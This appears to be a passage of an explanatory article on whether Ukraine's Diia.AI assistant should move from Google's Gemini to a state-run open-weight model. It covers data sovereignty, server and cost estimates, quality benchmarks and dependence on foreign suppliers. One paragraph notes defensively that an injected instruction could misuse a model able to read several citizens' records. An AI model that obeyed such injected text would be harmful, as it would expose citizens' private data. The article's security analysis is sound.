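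The ministry says this will let it train models "without the risk of data leakage", which no outside data centre can guarantee. How much this risk matters depends on the data. Descriptions of public services can safely be held anywhere, but if staff trained the Diia AI LLM on citizens' real messages, those messages would go to a company in Poland. That would also be hard to reconcile with *AI Factory* (2026), Ukraine's entry in the OECD's database, which says all critical data should be processed and stored only inside the country.

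### What changes when the ministry runs the model

An open-weight model is a set of files that the ministry can copy to its own servers and run without contacting the company that made it. Google would no longer receive citizens' messages, and neither Google nor the US government could stop the assistant by closing an account.

The assistant could also become more useful. A model inside the secure perimeter could read people's records, so it could check whether a sole trader's income exceeds the limit for their tax group. Users would no longer see mistakes caused by removing and restoring names.

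However, the ministry shouldn't drop the filter entirely. Staff, contractors and hackers could misuse a system that holds full messages and registry data together. An injected instruction that is harmless while the model sees no records could do damage if the model could access several people's records. Diia would still have to give the model only the logged-in user's records, and only those the question requires.

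Other jobs would pass from Google to the ministry:

- Engineers would have to keep enough servers running for the busiest hour, including at night and during power cuts.
- They would have to fix security flaws in the software that runs the model, and protect the servers from Russian hackers and missiles.
- The ministry would decide when to change models. No deadline would force it to, but nobody would improve the model for it either.

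Moving from Google to a Ukrainian operator such as Kyivstar would not automatically make the assistant harder to attack. In December 2023 Russian hackers disabled Kyivstar's network and cut off millions of customers, many of them for days. The attack showed how hard it is for an operator to defend its systems, though Kyivstar has had every reason to improve its security since.

Borniakov said in 2025 that servers for government products would be in Ukraine as a matter of principle. A second site abroad would protect the assistant better. Finance.ua has reported a plan for a data centre abroad to hold state data, which might serve as that second site if it had AI chips.

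### How many servers would it take?

For a rough estimate, suppose each message requires 5,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, and each user sends five messages a month, the same figures used to estimate Gemini's cost. Suppose also that a tenth of a day's messages arrive in the busiest hour, and that traffic briefly reaches three times that hour's average, for example after the government announces a new payment.

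The choice of model matters a great deal. Gemma 4 26B has 26 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion of them for each token. A model performs roughly two calculations for each parameter it uses, so one message takes:

2 × 4 billion × 5,500 tokens = 44 trillion calculations

A DGX B200 server has eight chips and can do about 18 quadrillion calculations a second in the 16-bit format many models use. While a model writes a reply, the chips spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. If the server therefore ran at 5% of its top speed, it could handle about 20 messages a second. Each server might draw 20 kilowatts, including cooling.

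| Users in a month | Messages per second at the peak | Servers | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million, as in the app's first month | 42 | 3 | 60 kW |
| 5.75 million, a quarter of Diia's 23 million users | 80 | 4 | 80 kW |
| All 23 million | 319 | 16 | 320 kW |

These numbers are small for a national service. Even the servers in the last row would use only about a tenth of the capacity of a 3-megawatt data centre. A second site able to carry the full load would double the number of servers, and voice mode would need extra capacity to process speech.

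Saving money is a poor reason for Ukraine to replace Gemini with a model it controls, because Google currently charges nothing. Serving 3 million users from two sites would take six servers, which would cost 3 million dollars if each cost half a million. Gemini 3.8 Flash would cost about 2.2 million dollars a year for the same traffic at 2027 list prices, so the servers could pay for themselves in a few years, before counting staff and electricity. But Gemini Flash-Lite would cost only about 400,000 dollars a year.

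The estimate of 16 servers could be several times too low. Gemma 3 27B uses all its 27 billion parameters for every token, almost seven times as many as Gemma 4 26B, so at the same efficiency it would need 108 servers to serve all 23 million users. A model that reasons at length before it answers would also need more servers.

Reports differ on which model Siaivo will build on. InternetUA says Gemma 3, while Економічна правда says Gemma 4. Gemma 3 comes in a 4-billion-parameter size, so the team may have used it for the small trial model and chosen Gemma 4 for the large one. For Diia.AI, the choice could determine whether the model fits in the AI Factory as it stands.

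### Would the answers be as good?

No published test seems to compare Siaivo with Gemini, and a meaningful comparison is hardly possible until the large model is finished. The closest evidence is the Ukrainian LLM Leaderboard, which the ministry's AI centre launched in August 2026 with the Ukrainian Catholic University and the lang-uk initiative. Developers had often checked models' Ukrainian with machine-translated English tests, which hid mistakes specific to Ukrainian. The leaderboard combines Ukrainian and adapted international tests of translation, reading, school exam questions, logic and following instructions.

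Three kinds of model were among the early leaders, according to InternetUA:

| Model | Who made it | Where it did well |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, with reasoning switched on | Google | Following instructions and logic |
| MamayLM, in sizes of 12 and 27 billion parameters | The Bulgarian institute INSAIT, from Gemma 3 | Translation and logic |
| Lapa 0.1.2 | A Ukrainian developer community | Translation |

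InternetUA gives no scores and doesn't mention a result for Gemini, so the ranking can't show how much quality Diia.AI would lose by switching. But it suggests the ministry doesn't need to wait for Siaivo, because Google's ordinary Gemma 4, which the ministry could download today, ranked alongside models that other teams had specially trained for Ukrainian.

Kyslyi made a similar point in a June interview with 24 Канал. He said that the largest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are hard to match on answer quality, but that open models are already good enough for most tasks. He said small ones such as Gemma 4 give decent answers from the start and would have the right context if developers connected them to the right sources. Diia.AI already works this way, so its model only has to read the rules accurately, which is easier than recalling them without the text.

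General language tests don't measure the assistant's main task, though. A model could do well on school exams and still confuse two benefits with similar names or fill in the wrong details when it calls a service. The leaderboard's developers plan to add tests on legal and administrative texts, but the test messages the ministry prepared before the launch are better suited to this purpose. The ministry could run them through Gemini and Gemma, have people mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and publish the error rates.

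### Has the ministry oversold the national model?

According to Економічна правда, the ministry promised that Siaivo would become the core of a new stage in digitalising the state, helping the government make decisions faster and improve its services. In January 2026 the ministry's AI site ran an interview titled "Laying the foundation for Ukraine's Gemini". The comparison was misleading, since Gemini is a family of some of the world's most capable models and Siaivo is an adaptation of a much smaller one.

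Kyslyi makes a more modest defence, arguing that keeping personal data in Ukraine matters more than matching the largest models. Most training text is in English, and Russian text is far more common online than Ukrainian, so Russian propaganda gets into models along with it. Adding good Ukrainian data makes models better at the language and reduces the share of propaganda in their training data. He concedes that a national model will only partly remove the stilted phrases that people associate with AI.

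The argument about data is a convincing reason to collect Ukrainian texts, which other developers could use even if few people used Siaivo itself. But it does not show that Diia.AI needs a national model. Keeping messages in Ukraine requires Ukrainian servers, which could run any open-weight model. If the model is a commodity, as Kyslyi told Reuters, the servers and the testing matter more to Diia.AI than whether Siaivo arrives in January.

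### How independent would Ukraine be?

A system run by Ukraine would still rely on foreign companies for nearly every part. If those companies withdrew, the assistant would keep running on the equipment and files Ukraine already had, but would deteriorate over months or years, whereas Google can stop providing Gemini within minutes.

| Supplier | What it provides | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
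| Google | The Gemma model that Siaivo builds on | Google could stop releasing new versions or change the terms for them |
| NVIDIA | Chips, servers and software to manage them | Ukraine might not get spare parts, updates or more chips |
| Kyivstar and VEON | Money and engineers for Siaivo, and possibly a data centre | Either company could change its priorities |
| Beyond.pl | Computing power for training | Ukraine would have to train new versions elsewhere |

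The base model's licence makes some difference. Google's terms for Gemma 3 let it restrict use that it believes breaks its rules, and require developers to pass those rules on with any derived model. Gemma 4's Apache 2.0 licence doesn't include these terms. In practice Google couldn't switch off either model on a Ukrainian server, but a government would rather not depend on software whose maker can say the government has lost the right to use it.

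Dependence on foreign chips is harder to escape. Ukraine makes no chips that could do this work, and the US government already controls exports of advanced chips to some countries. Buying spares early would reduce the effect of a future restriction but would tie up money in hardware that quickly becomes outdated.

Kyivstar is a Ukrainian operator, but its parent company, VEON, is foreign, trades on Nasdaq and answers to shareholders around the world. VEON also plans to bring in more outside technology. In September, Telecompaper's *MeetKai takes sovereign AI built on Nvidia to Veon markets* reported that the AI company MeetKai would introduce its platform, built on NVIDIA equipment, at VEON's operators, beginning with Kyivstar. The companies call this "sovereign AI", but "sovereign" here mainly refers to where the computers are.

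InternetUA reports that the developers will hand Siaivo over to the state after testing and publish the basic version. The ministry could then keep running the model even if Kyivstar stopped working on it. But the ministry would still need people who can retrain it, and the team that knows how currently works for Kyivstar.

### What other governments do

Like Ukraine, Britain has used a company's closed model for a government chatbot. GOV.UK Chat used OpenAI's GPT-4o when the government tested it with businesses in late 2024. The chatbot answered from published government guidance and didn't look up anyone's records, so the model needed less information about each person than Diia.AI could use.

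France built Albert, an assistant intended mainly for civil servants, on open-weight models that the state runs itself. Officials can check Albert's answers before acting on them, and there are far fewer officials than citizens. Albert shows that a government can run such models, but not that it can do so for millions of people without an expert to check the answers. Running its own model for everyone who uses Diia would be harder for Ukraine than what either country has done.

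### Moving part of the work first

The ministry could gradually move Diia.AI's work from Google's cloud into Diia's secure perimeter. An in-house model could first take the questions that depend on a person's own records. Gemini could continue to handle general questions about services, including sudden peaks that would overload a small data centre.

To do this, Diia would need a program inside the perimeter that routes each message. The program might send a sensitive message to Google by mistake, so the ministry would have to keep the filter on that route. The ministry would also have to test both models after every change in the services. In return, it would learn how its own model performs with real users while still being able to fall back on Gemini.

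A split system would protect Ukraine against losing Gemini only if the state servers could take over the general questions too. By the estimate above, three servers would be enough for the app's first-month traffic, and with fewer, users could wait in a queue. The ministry could test this by switching Gemini off for an hour on a quiet night.
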